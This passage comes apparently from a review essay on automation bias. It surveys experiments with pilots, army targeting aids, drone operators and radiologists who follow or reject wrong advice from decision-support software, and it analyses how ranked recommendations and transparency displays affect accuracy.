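Kathleen Mosier, working with Skitka and others, ran similar tests with professional pilots for *Automation Bias* (1998). The pilots flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, they made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded them that the cockpit had five indicators of an engine fire besides the central alerting system.

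During the flight, the alerting system signaled a fire that the other indicators did not confirm. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots' own rule makes this good evidence of a commission error. Without that rule, one could defend the shutdown as a sensible choice. Crews train for losing one engine, whereas ignoring a real fire could be fatal, and a pilot who has never seen a false fire warning has good reason to believe the next one. Some of the pilots may have reasoned this way in the simulator and more cautiously on the questionnaire. They may also have doubted themselves more than they trusted the computer. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely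 may assume they have missed something.

When explaining the shutdown, some of the pilots also remembered other indicators that had confirmed the fire, though none of these had been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and reports it from both the 1998 study and another in 2001. In her interpretation, experience can work against pilots because they come to see what they expect to see.

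The false memories don't show when the error happened. A pilot might have misread the instruments during the flight, or never looked at them and filled in the gap later when asked for a reason. Either way, when investigators interview an operator about a wrong decision, the operator's sincere statement that they cross-checked the computer's advice is weak evidence that they did.

Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, although the experimenters' attempts to make some pilots feel more accountable had no significant effect. The correlation does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

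Pilots who notice a conflict can respond to it well. Mosier also describes a 2007 study in which pilots diagnosed problems from cockpit information that was sometimes contradictory. When the information conflicted, pilots generally took longer, looked at more of it and double-checked more. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. The extra checking fits the attentional explanation of automation bias better than the idea that pilots defer to computers as authorities, because a deferential pilot would have no reason to slow down when information conflicted.

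A false alarm is a poor model of a wrong ranking in one respect. The fire message called for one response, a drill that pilots know by heart, while an operator with a ranked list has to choose between alternatives and isn't expected to give the same answer each time. The false memories may carry over more readily to ranked lists. An operator who has to explain picking the top option could recall reasons that played no part in the choice, and could easily find such reasons in the list.

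### Where the ice is, or what to do about it

After an alarm, software can either describe the problem or tell the pilot what to do. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared the two approaches using ice on an aircraft. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the situation worse.

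Each of 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do. Both displays used information from a "smart icing system" that was sometimes wrong. Sarter and Schroeder also varied whether the pilot was familiar with the kind of icing, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

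Pilots with either display handled icing better than unaided pilots when the information was right, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information hurt performance especially when pilots used the command display or faced an unfamiliar kind of icing.

One probable reason is that the status display leaves the pilot to work out the response. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail may notice, while deciding what to do, that the aircraft is not behaving as it should with ice there. The command display removes that step. Cummings and Guerlain had the same worry about missile controllers.

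But pilots who got the wrong location from the status display did worse than pilots who got nothing, even though they chose every action themselves. The same could happen with an unranked shortlist, because if the software has a wrong figure for a missile's fuel, that figure stays on the screen when the ranking is removed.

Sarter and Schroeder write that status displays may be preferable to commands in high-risk fields such as space flight, medicine and process control, unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. Perfect reliability is a very demanding condition. If correct commands help pilots more than correct status information does, perhaps by saving time, then at some level of reliability short of 100% that gain would outweigh the larger loss from occasional wrong commands. If commands have no such advantage, status displays are the better choice wherever errors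 are possible.

The experiment's relevance to ranked lists depends on what the list shows. For an operator in a hurry, a list that gives only the options' names and their order is close to a command. A list that also shows each option's fuel, timing and risks contains something like a status display, which the operator can use to question the ranking. Sarter and Schroeder didn't test anything between a command and a status display, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would read those figures after seeing which option came first.

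### Dispatchers who turned down most suggestions

These experiments are now between 25 and 32 years old, and no recent study seems to have repeated any of them on a flight deck. Some newer evidence from the ground suggests that people use advice sparingly. Aerospace America reports that Alaska Airlines began a six-month trial of route-planning software called Flyways in mid-2020. While dispatchers planned a route, the software alerted them to possible improvements, such as a small change of path that would catch a better wind and save a few minutes. They accepted 32% of its suggestions.

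Dispatchers may have had good reasons to reject the other 68%, such as traffic or weather that the software hadn't accounted for properly, so the figure doesn't show algorithm aversion. It also doesn't contradict Layton and colleagues, because the dispatchers were already building their own plan when the suggestion arrived, and that plan was their default, unlike the pilots who saw the computer's detour at once. Rejecting a suggestion usually added a few minutes of flying time at most. In January 2021, the airline began a multiyear contract for the software.

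## Army targeting aids that show every option, the best three or only the best

A ranked list falls between the status display and the command display in the icing experiment. In 2007 Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested ranked lists of different lengths in a simulated ground battle, in which participants chose which enemy unit to attack and which friendly unit to use. One version of the software set out the relevant data without ranking the options. The other versions showed a ranking of every option, the best three or only the best one.

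### From aircraft to ground targets

The experiment built on a simpler one from 1990 by Crocoll and Coury. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) summarises both. Participants in the 1990 experiment had to identify aircraft and engage the hostile ones. Software that sometimes made mistakes gave them either status information about an aircraft or a recommendation about what it was. Its mistakes did more harm when they came as recommendations, as they later did in the icing experiment.

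In the ground battle, a map showed enemy units, friendly battalions, friendly artillery and a headquarters. Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and match it with a friendly one. They had one of four aids:

- The information aid listed possible pairings with data such as the distance between the two units and their distance from headquarters, and left the decision to the participant.
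- The full list put every possible pairing in order of priority.
- The short list gave the top three pairings.
- The single recommendation gave only the best pairing.

The software was right on either 80% or 60% of trials. When it was right, all four aids made decisions more accurate. The ranked aids helped more than the information aid, and shorter lists helped more than longer ones, so the single recommendation did best. The ranked aids also made decisions significantly faster.

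When the software was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three ranked aids but not with the information aid. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) also reports that the fall was largest with the single recommendation, and that wrong advice left participants less accurate than they were with no aid. The Tomahawk experiment had no comparison with unaided performance, so the evidence that wrong advice caused the errors is stronger here.

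The case against ranking itself is weaker, because the full ranked list and the information aid's unranked list probably differed in more than their order. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that people did better with the information aid partly because it did not hide the raw data. If the ranked list left out the distances, participants had less to check it against, and the missing data could account for some or all of the harm. The aids' mistakes may not have been equivalent either, since a wrong first choice is always a wrong answer, while one wrong distance in a table may not change which pairing looks best.

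Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend a "moderate" level of automation for high-risk decisions, with room for the operator's own input. That may be sensible, but the experiment doesn't identify a safe moderate level. Even with the full list, which they class as low decision automation, accuracy fell sharply when the list was wrong.

### Why better software made each mistake worse

Wrong advice did more damage when the software was 80% reliable than when it was 60% reliable. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this a paradox of automation. People seldom see highly reliable software fail, so they are more likely to follow it uncritically when it does.

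This doesn't make the less reliable software safer. Over 100 decisions, the 80% version gives wrong advice 20 times and the 60% version 40 times. Wrong advice would do more total harm to accuracy with the 80% version only if each wrong answer reduced accuracy more than twice as much as it does with the 60% version. The 80% version also gives right advice 20 more times. Designers should expect operators to be less prepared for each mistake as the software improves, but that doesn't justify making it less reliable.

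### How often people went wrong

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo show the accuracy results in a chart without giving percentages. A later experiment with nearly the same task gives percentages, but only for a single recommendation. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012), Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues tested 100 people aged 18 to 28. Half were chosen for gene variants associated with low activity of an enzyme that converts dopamine to norepinephrine in the brain, and half for variants associated with high activity.

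The map showed three enemy units and six friendly artillery units, which made 18 possible pairings. Only artillery could attack, and only within 20 km. Participants had to favour the pairing with the shortest distance and break ties by closeness to headquarters. They had ten seconds for each decision and could click a button to see the distances the software had used to make its recommendation.

Each participant did 50 trials without the software, then 50 in which it was always right, then 200 in which it was right 80% of the time. The experimenters told participants only that the software was highly but not perfectly reliable.

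| Share of correct decisions | Low-enzyme group | High-enzyme group |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Software always right | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| 80% reliable, advice right | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| 80% reliable, advice wrong | 86.5% | 75.4% |

Even if every error on a wrong-advice trial came from following the software, the chance of accepting a wrong recommendation, *b*, was at most 13.5% in the low-enzyme group and 24.6% in the high-enzyme group. By comparison, Skitka's students obeyed 65% of false directives. The low-enzyme group was slightly more accurate with wrong advice than with none, but the trials without software always came first, so practice may have hidden some of the harm.

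Under-reliance led these participants to make more errors than over-reliance did. With the 80% reliable software, the average participant made about 15 errors on the 160 trials with right advice and about 8 on the 40 trials with wrong advice. Following the software would have avoided all 15, although some of these errors may have come from running out of time. But participants' scepticism was still worthwhile overall, because they scored about 89% and would have scored only 80% by always accepting the advice.

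The participants seem to have noticed when something looked wrong. Unlike the students in the Tomahawk experiment, they took longer on trials where the advice was wrong. The low-enzyme group checked the distances on these trials more than twice as often as the high-enzyme group, while both groups seldom checked when the advice was right. The participants could not know in advance which recommendations were wrong, so the map must have prompted some of this checking.

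The low error rates are limited evidence about real targeting, because everything needed to correct the software was on the screen and fixed rules determined the answer. In the Tomahawk experiment, by contrast, the ranking was wrong because the algorithm couldn't use some of the intelligence. An operator then has to decide how much that intelligence matters, which is harder than comparing distances.

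Parasuraman and colleagues say the genetic result needs replication, preferably in larger samples, before anyone can draw firm conclusions about using genes to select operators.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

If recommendations cause automation bias, software that only describes a problem should be safer. Manzey and colleagues tested this with 56 engineering students who looked after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Fourteen students diagnosed and repaired faults on their own. The other 42 had software that diagnosed each fault. Of these, a third worked out the repair themselves, a third also got a list of the repair steps, and a third had software that carried out the steps once they approved.

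The software diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then got one wrong. Six of the 14 students who were given only a diagnosis followed the wrong one, as did seven of those who were also given a list of steps and five of those whose software did the repair. The differences between the groups were not significant. Of the 14 students without the software, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so most of the errors probably came from following the software.

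Manzey and colleagues conclude that the risk of a commission error did not depend on the degree of automation (how much of the whole task the software did). With only 14 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. There was also little reason to expect one, because all three groups saw the same diagnosis and differed only in the help they got afterward.

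Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that software is safe as long as a person chooses the action. A diagnosis is status information, and 43% of the students given only a diagnosis followed it when it was wrong. Rovira's information aid, by contrast, described several possible pairings without favouring any. Whether software gives people a single answer may matter more than whether it describes or recommends.

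The experimenters had warned the students to check each diagnosis, and most did. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. But they spent no longer on each reading than usual, while the students who caught the mistake slowed down. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". It would be a problem for anyone monitoring the use of a ranked list by recording which options an operator opened, because the operator might open them all without comparing them properly.

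A second experiment, with 88 students, used the version that also did the repairs. Half of the students saw it make a mistake at the start of the session. At the end, it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier mistake followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Manzey and colleagues report this difference as significant (p < .03), although the standard correction for small samples would raise the p-value to about .05.

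The experiment did not support the prediction, from the attentional account of automation bias, that errors steadily increase as the software continues to be right. Among students who had seen no earlier mistake, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, compared with three of 22 after 20 correct ones. The difference was not significant, and a few hours in a laboratory may be too short for complacency to develop fully.

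### When software gives no advice at all

Software can fail by giving wrong advice or by giving none. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues study the first failure after a run of correct advice. They link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency.

The distinction matters for a much-cited result called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where they defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. More automation went with better performance and less work when the software worked properly. It also went with poorer situation awareness, or knowledge of what was going on, and with worse performance when the software failed.

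The meta-analysis compared the order of results within each study, not their size, so it shows a general direction but not how much performance people gain or lose. Its measure of performance after a failure came from nine studies in which the software stopped working and people had to take over by hand. It did not include the wrong-advice results from Rovira and colleagues, Crocoll and Coury, or the icing experiment. The lumberjack effect is therefore stronger evidence about losing an aid than about being misled by one.

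The meta-analysis also found a much steeper trade-off when software went from analysing information to selecting an action. This finding seems to support leaving the choice to the operator, but the figure for performance after a failure appears to come from only two experiments, both by Manzey's group, and in both the software stopped working.

Researchers disagree about whether the effect applies to experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested trained operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator and found no support for it. Wickens and colleagues object that a valve in the plant failed, while the software guiding the operators kept working. They also note that the experiment didn't measure routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect a difference. These objections are reasonable, and the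 first is especially serious because good software should help people deal with a broken valve. But Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to complex, real work is still an open question.

### What this means for the length of a list

Asking operators to add their own options to a ranked list could make them think about it, but may also worsen performance. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), thirty people did a simulated control task with several divisions of labour between person and computer. Performance was significantly worse when both generated the options than when either did so alone. People may have spent time thinking of options the computer already had, or possibly comparing two sets when one would have been enough.

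They also found that people had a lower workload and better situation awareness when the computer selected the option, although their performance was only slightly better. This runs against the common worry that people lose track of a situation when software chooses for them.

Of these experiments, only the one by Rovira and colleagues varied how many ranked options people saw. Crocoll and Coury varied the kind of advice, Manzey and colleagues varied how much the software did after its diagnosis, and Endsley and Kaber varied how people and computers shared the work. Results from the other experiments may help explain why people follow bad advice, but they can't show whether three options are better than one.

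Rovira's results give only modest support to longer lists. When the software was right, accuracy was lower with a ranked list of every pairing than with a single recommendation. When the software was wrong, accuracy still fell sharply with the full list. If that fall was smaller than with a single recommendation, as Manzey and colleagues' account implies, the choice of length depends on the software's reliability. At 80% reliability, right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so a full list would improve overall accuracy only if it gained more than four percentage points on wrong-advice trials for every point it lost on the others. At 60% reliability, it would need to gain more than 1.5.

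A longer list could also help operators find the right pairing after they reject a wrong first option. A full list always includes the right pairing and a list of three might, but a single wrong recommendation leaves it out. Operators could therefore accept a wrong first option just as often with a full list and still be more accurate overall, because *c* would rise in the accuracy formula while *b* stayed the same. These accuracy figures don't separate changes in *b* from changes in *c*. To do that, an experiment would have to show the same distances with every list, control where the right pairing appeared when the first option was wrong, and record which pairing people chose as well as whether it was right.

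## Drone operators choosing between a first and a second recommended plan

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), each participant played the operator of a mixed team of unmanned vehicles in 24 missions. For each mission, the software recommended a top plan, A, and a secondary plan, B. Because there were only two options, rejecting A meant choosing B. The accuracy figures therefore show how often participants accepted a wrong first option, which Rovira's figures could not show.

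Plan A was the right choice in five of the eight missions, and plan B in the other three. The software, like the Tomahawk ranking, made errors when it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Participants received this information in messages, along with other messages that were irrelevant to the choice.

### What the displays showed

Participants did eight missions with each of three displays, which differed in transparency, meaning how much of its reasoning, forecasts and uncertainty the software shows the operator. The displays followed a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. They adapted it from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the things around them, understands what they mean together and predicts what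 will happen next. The model applies the same steps to the software:

- Level 1 covers what the software is doing, including its goals and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers why, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the forecast is.

Mercado's plainest display gave only the basic plan, such as sending a particular boat to search one sector. The second added the reasons for the plan, using a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed uncertainty by making the affected wedge or vehicle icon see-through and adding a line of text, for example that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain.

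Chen and colleagues don't think operators always need all three levels, since someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. They also don't expect more transparency to produce more trust, because a display that reveals unreliable software should make people trust the software less. They want operators to accept right advice and reject wrong advice, and would consider a display a partial failure if it only helped operators accept right advice.

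### How often people kept plan A and switched to plan B

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, gives Mercado's percentages for the two fuller displays. The figures for the plainest display can be calculated from the differences it reports. The last column below combines the two rates using the accuracy formula, with *r* = 0.625 and *c* = 1.

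| Display | Kept plan A when it was right | Switched to plan B when A was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | about 76% | about 55% | about 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | about 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | about 86% |

When the first plan was wrong, participants using the plainest display accepted it about 45% of the time, which directly measures *b* for a ranked choice. When the first plan was right, they rejected it about 24% of the time. The first plan was right more often than not, so the two kinds of error were about equally common. In every 100 missions, participants would wrongly accept the first plan about 17 times and wrongly reject it about 15 times. With the fullest display, they would make each error about seven times.

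Always choosing plan A would have scored 62.5%, so participants' own judgement added less than six percentage points with the plainest display and more than 23 with the fullest.

Giving reasons helped operators both keep plan A when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Remarks about uncertainty mainly helped them reject a wrong plan A, and the two-point gain in keeping a right one was not significant. If these remarks had only made operators doubt the software in general, they would have rejected more right plans as well as more wrong ones.

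The fuller displays did not slow participants down or increase their workload. Participants trusted the software's choices more with the fullest display than with the plainest, which is a little surprising because the software was wrong three times in eight. Perhaps they rated it higher because they could see when to overrule it. Their trust in the displayed information did not change, as Mercado and colleagues had expected, because that information was always accurate.

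Automation bias may not account for all of the 45% figure, because some participants may have missed or misunderstood the relevant message, and Mercado and colleagues had no condition that showed both plans unranked. Each participant saw only three wrong first plans per display, so the averages are a poor guide to how much individuals varied.

### Where more explanation stopped helping

Stowers and colleagues ran a follow-up that separated uncertainty from the software's other forecasts. According to Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, operators did best when the display included uncertainty, mostly because they rejected more wrong plans. This fits Mercado's result, but Bhaskara points out that Stowers and colleagues did not report the statistics needed to tell whether the differences were significant. Trust did not rise significantly this time, and the display with uncertainty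 was rated the least usable.

Results from the US Army's RoboLeader studies are less encouraging. RoboLeader is experimental software that supervises several vehicles and reports to a human operator. In a study by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy of one crewed and two robotic vehicles through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages. When something happened on the route, RoboLeader recommended a change, which participants could accept or reject. Four of its six recommendations in each scenario were correct.

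One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw a short reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour. The second group accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than either of the others. All three groups were about equally likely to reject a correct one.

The age of a fog report matters to a convoy, although Barnes and colleagues describe the extra information as superfluous. Participants may have had difficulty because they couldn't tell whether fog reported an hour ago had since lifted. Wright and colleagues themselves thought the detail made the situation more ambiguous. If they are right, the experiment shows that information can do harm when people can't interpret it, and a longer but clear explanation might not have had the same effect.

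Average trust in RoboLeader was lowest in the group that accepted the fewest wrong recommendations and highest in the group with the extra detail. A designer who chose between those two groups' displays by trust ratings would have picked the one whose users accepted more wrong recommendations.

Wright's doctoral dissertation (2016) reports this experiment and a second one in which participants had more information about their surroundings. Participants in the second experiment rejected RoboLeader's advice more often, whatever explanation came with it, and access to its reasons had little effect on complacent behaviour. An explanation may matter most when operators have little else to check the advice against.

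In another experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants chose among three routes for a squad of soldiers and a robot. Those who saw reasons used less fuel than those who saw only basic information. Adding predictions of how each route would affect the whole mission's resources partly reversed this saving. Battery use did not differ. Bhaskara concludes from five such studies that showing reasons generally helps, but that adding predictions and uncertainty doesn't reliably help further.

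### Better judgement or a more persuasive first choice

Mercado's results suggest that giving reasons for a recommendation helps operators catch a wrong first choice. But reasons might instead make any first choice more persuasive, and the same worry applies to explanations in medical aids. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* cites evidence for both views. Transparency usually helped people accept and reject advice correctly, but some experiments found no benefit, and in others people became less accurate because they agreed too readily.

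Overall accuracy can't settle the matter, because it can rise in either case. If reasons improve judgement, *b* should fall without a matching fall in *a*. If they only persuade, *a* and *b* should rise together. Researchers often convert the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, which is how well people tell right advice from wrong, and a measure of bias, which is how inclined they are to accept advice in general:

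**sensitivity = z(*a*) − z(*b*)**

**bias = −½ [z(*a*) + z(*b*)]**

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative bias means the person leans towards accepting.

The first formula, applied to Mercado's averages, gives a sensitivity of about 0.8 when the display shows only plans, 1.6 when it adds reasons and 2.1 when it also adds uncertainty. Bias barely changes when the display adds reasons (−0.29 to −0.34) and moves towards zero when it also adds uncertainty (−0.17). Using group averages is cruder than calculating these figures for each person, but judgement clearly improves as the display adds information.

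Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. In their first experiment, 73 students at the University of Western Australia each chose between plan A and plan B in 150 missions, and the software put the right plan first 80% of the time. The better plan depended on which vehicle would arrive sooner, use less fuel and be harder to detect, after adjusting for conditions such as rain. When the software put the wrong plan first, it had missed one of these conditions or miscalculated its effect.

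The fuller display did not lead students to reject significantly more wrong recommendations, although it showed the software's calculation and should have made errors easier to spot. If the software had ignored the rain, for instance, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. Students accepted 92% of right recommendations with the fuller display, compared with 88% with the plainer one. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, did not change significantly, but their bias moved from −0.30 to −0.48, further towards accepting. In this experiment, showing the reasons seems mostly to have persuaded students to accept the software's advice.

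Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that their procedure had hidden a benefit, because students previewed each mission for six seconds before the advice appeared and the two displays alternated unpredictably. The preview left out the vehicles' scores, so it did not amount to judging before seeing the advice. A second experiment, with 88 students, dropped the preview and gave each display its own block of missions. Students again accepted correct advice more often, but overall they still did not use the advice more accurately.

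Being more easily persuaded was not necessarily bad for these students. When 80% of recommendations are right, accepting four more of every hundred right ones outweighs any increase in *b* of less than 16 percentage points. The first experiment's averages imply a sensitivity of about 1.8. Someone with that sensitivity would make the most right choices with a bias of about −0.77, so if all errors are equally harmful, even students with the fuller display were too sceptical.

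Several differences between the experiments could explain why Mercado's participants caught more mistakes. Mercado's software was wrong nearly twice as often, so its users had more reason to look for errors. Its explanations were accurate but incomplete, and the evidence against its recommendation came in a message. An operator who knows that the software picked plan A for its speed can quickly see the problem when the commander asks for something else. The Australian students had to find a fault within the calculation, which probably took more work. No one has tested these differences separately.

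The 2025 results are also unusual for this research group. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined their studies using the same type of task, fuller displays helped people use advice more accurately and decide faster, reduced their workload and increased their trust. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), another experiment on the task, found the same benefits. It also found that telling people whose trust was inappropriate to slow down and check the display carefully did not help. On balance, the evidence from this task suggests that fuller displays improve judgement, but an explanation can improve judgement and persuade at the same time.

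### Deadlines, stakes and confidence

A display that works in a quiet laboratory might fail when the operator is busy. Tatasciore and Loft tested this with a similar drone task in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. They report that more transparency did not make up for the accuracy lost under high time pressure or for the effects of an extra task. Fuller displays may still be worth having in those conditions, but designers can't count on them to offset the effects of a short deadline.

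The evidence on how stakes affect automation bias is mixed. In one earlier experiment with a similar task, people checked the advice more on high-risk missions and rejected more of the wrong recommendations. More transparency reduced checking without making decisions more accurate. People may have become complacent, or the display may already have given them what they would otherwise have looked up. In the first of the 2025 experiments, risk made no difference to accuracy. "High risk" there meant a larger deduction from a bonus of at most 30 Australian dollars, which is a poor substitute for the chance of losing a vehicle or killing someone.

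The same two experiments let students decide for each mission whether to see the fuller display. They chose it 39% of the time in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and about one student in five never chose it. In the first experiment, they chose it more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when it was labelled high-risk. They were no more accurate when they had the choice than when they were given either display. An explanation that appears only on request may therefore do little to help the operators who most need it.

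Telling people how confident the software is may also be less useful than Mercado's result suggests. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested advice labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident, from software that was right 75% of the time. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy. When confidence was lower, people rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. Mercado's display showed what the software was unsure about, such as the effect of fog on speed, which may have given operators something specific to check.

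### The same vehicles without a recommendation

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to supplying the condition that Mercado's experiment lacked. In it, 142 students chose between two vehicles in 120 missions. In half of the missions, the software marked one vehicle as its recommendation, and in the other half it showed the same kind of information about both vehicles but marked neither. Some students also saw the software's calculations, with or without a recommendation.

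Students chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with a recommendation and 85% without one, and they were about a second faster with it. The recommendation was right in 82.5% of missions, so students who had it also did better than the software would have done alone. This is good evidence against a general rule of removing recommendations.

But the comparison combines missions with right and wrong advice, so accuracy could have fallen substantially when the advice was wrong, despite the four-point overall gain. For instance, if the recommendation raised accuracy by eight points when it was right, it must have lowered accuracy by about 15 points when it was wrong. Comparing the choices of advised and unadvised students on the missions with wrong advice would show how much of *b* the recommendation causes.

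After each mission, students who had seen the calculations judged whether the calculations were accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one, a very small but statistically significant difference (p = .04). Gegoff and colleagues take this as a sign that people examine information more closely when they have to decide for themselves. Being asked every time may have made all the students check more than they otherwise would, in which case the experiment understates the difference.

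Their abstract also says that the extra information improved choices only when it came with a recommendation. The improvement was significant with a recommendation and not significant without one, but the difference between those two effects was not significant (p = .28). The experiment therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless to people choosing from an unranked pair.

Ranking two plans is the same as recommending one. With five plans, however, an operator who rejects the first still has to compare the other four, and may go back to the first after finding a fault in each of them, as some of Layton's pilots did with their routes.

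These experiments also don't show how experienced drone crews would behave under stress. The Australian students learned the task in about an hour or less, and the software told them after every mission whether they had chosen correctly. A real crew may learn much later that it chose the wrong plan, or never find out. Experienced operators might notice a bad plan sooner because they know what the software leaves out, but they might also reject good plans that differ from their usual practice. An experiment would need to record both how often operators accept bad plans and how often they reject good ones to tell whether experience helped.

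## Doctors given suggested diagnoses and scores

The students in the Australian drone experiments had learned their task within about an hour. Medical researchers can test people with years of training on real cases with known answers, which makes it easier to see whether expertise protects them from following wrong advice. Radiology suits these tests well because radiologists already read scans on a screen, where software can easily add a suggestion.

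### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a category from BI-RADS, a standard system for classifying breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each mammogram was a category that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system and controlled which suggestions were wrong. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

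The table combines the accuracy results with details of the three groups from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Readers | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
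| Very experienced | 5 | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. These often-quoted drops don't measure the harm done by wrong suggestions, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. Part of each drop probably comes from right suggestions raising accuracy. If the inexperienced readers would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions would have added 30 percentage points and wrong ones taken away 30. Since right suggestions were more than twice as common, the system would then have helped overall.

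Across the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced readers' score works out at about 62%. Whether the suggestions helped them depends on whether they would have scored lower alone. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%, which is higher than the moderately experienced readers' score of about 64% and just below the very experienced readers' score of about 71%. The inexperienced readers scored below 70% because they overrode a fifth of the right suggestions and corrected only a fifth of the wrong ones, and more of the suggestions were right than wrong.

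The results also show that *b* was at most about 80% for the inexperienced readers and 55% for the very experienced. These are upper limits because some of the wrong answers may not have matched the suggestion.

According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced readers gave the system a median rating of nine out of ten for accuracy and gave their own skill a two. Someone who believes those ratings has good reason to follow the software. Their mistake may mainly have been to overestimate its reliability, which the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged them to do.

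They were also more likely than the other two groups to follow suggestions that were too high, which generally means that the suggestions overstated the likelihood of cancer. They might have done this as much out of caution as deference, since a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary follow-up.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. A system used in a clinic would presumably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, so doctors might be less prepared for each error, as participants in the army targeting experiment were.

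*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included unaided readings, which the mammography experiment lacked. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI findings and once without. They rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of an artery. Some of the AI findings were false alarms that pointed to harmless variations in the arteries.

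On the scans with false alarms, 19 of the inexperienced readers' 30 ratings were "unremarkable" without the AI, but only seven of 30 were with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the very experienced. The false alarms clearly made the inexperienced readers more suspicious, though not necessarily enough to diagnose an aneurysm.

The very experienced readers may have resisted the false alarms only because there were few such readers and they happened to be good. An AI finding on a brain scan is also easier to check than a BI-RADS category. The finding points to one place, which an expert can examine, while the category sums up a whole examination, so checking it properly means doing most of the reading again.

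### Advice that is hard to check

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, argue that it matters how demanding it is to check whether the computer is right, which they call verification complexity. It is low when someone can check a warning by reading a fuel gauge, and high when a doctor has to work through a patient's history to check a diagnosis.

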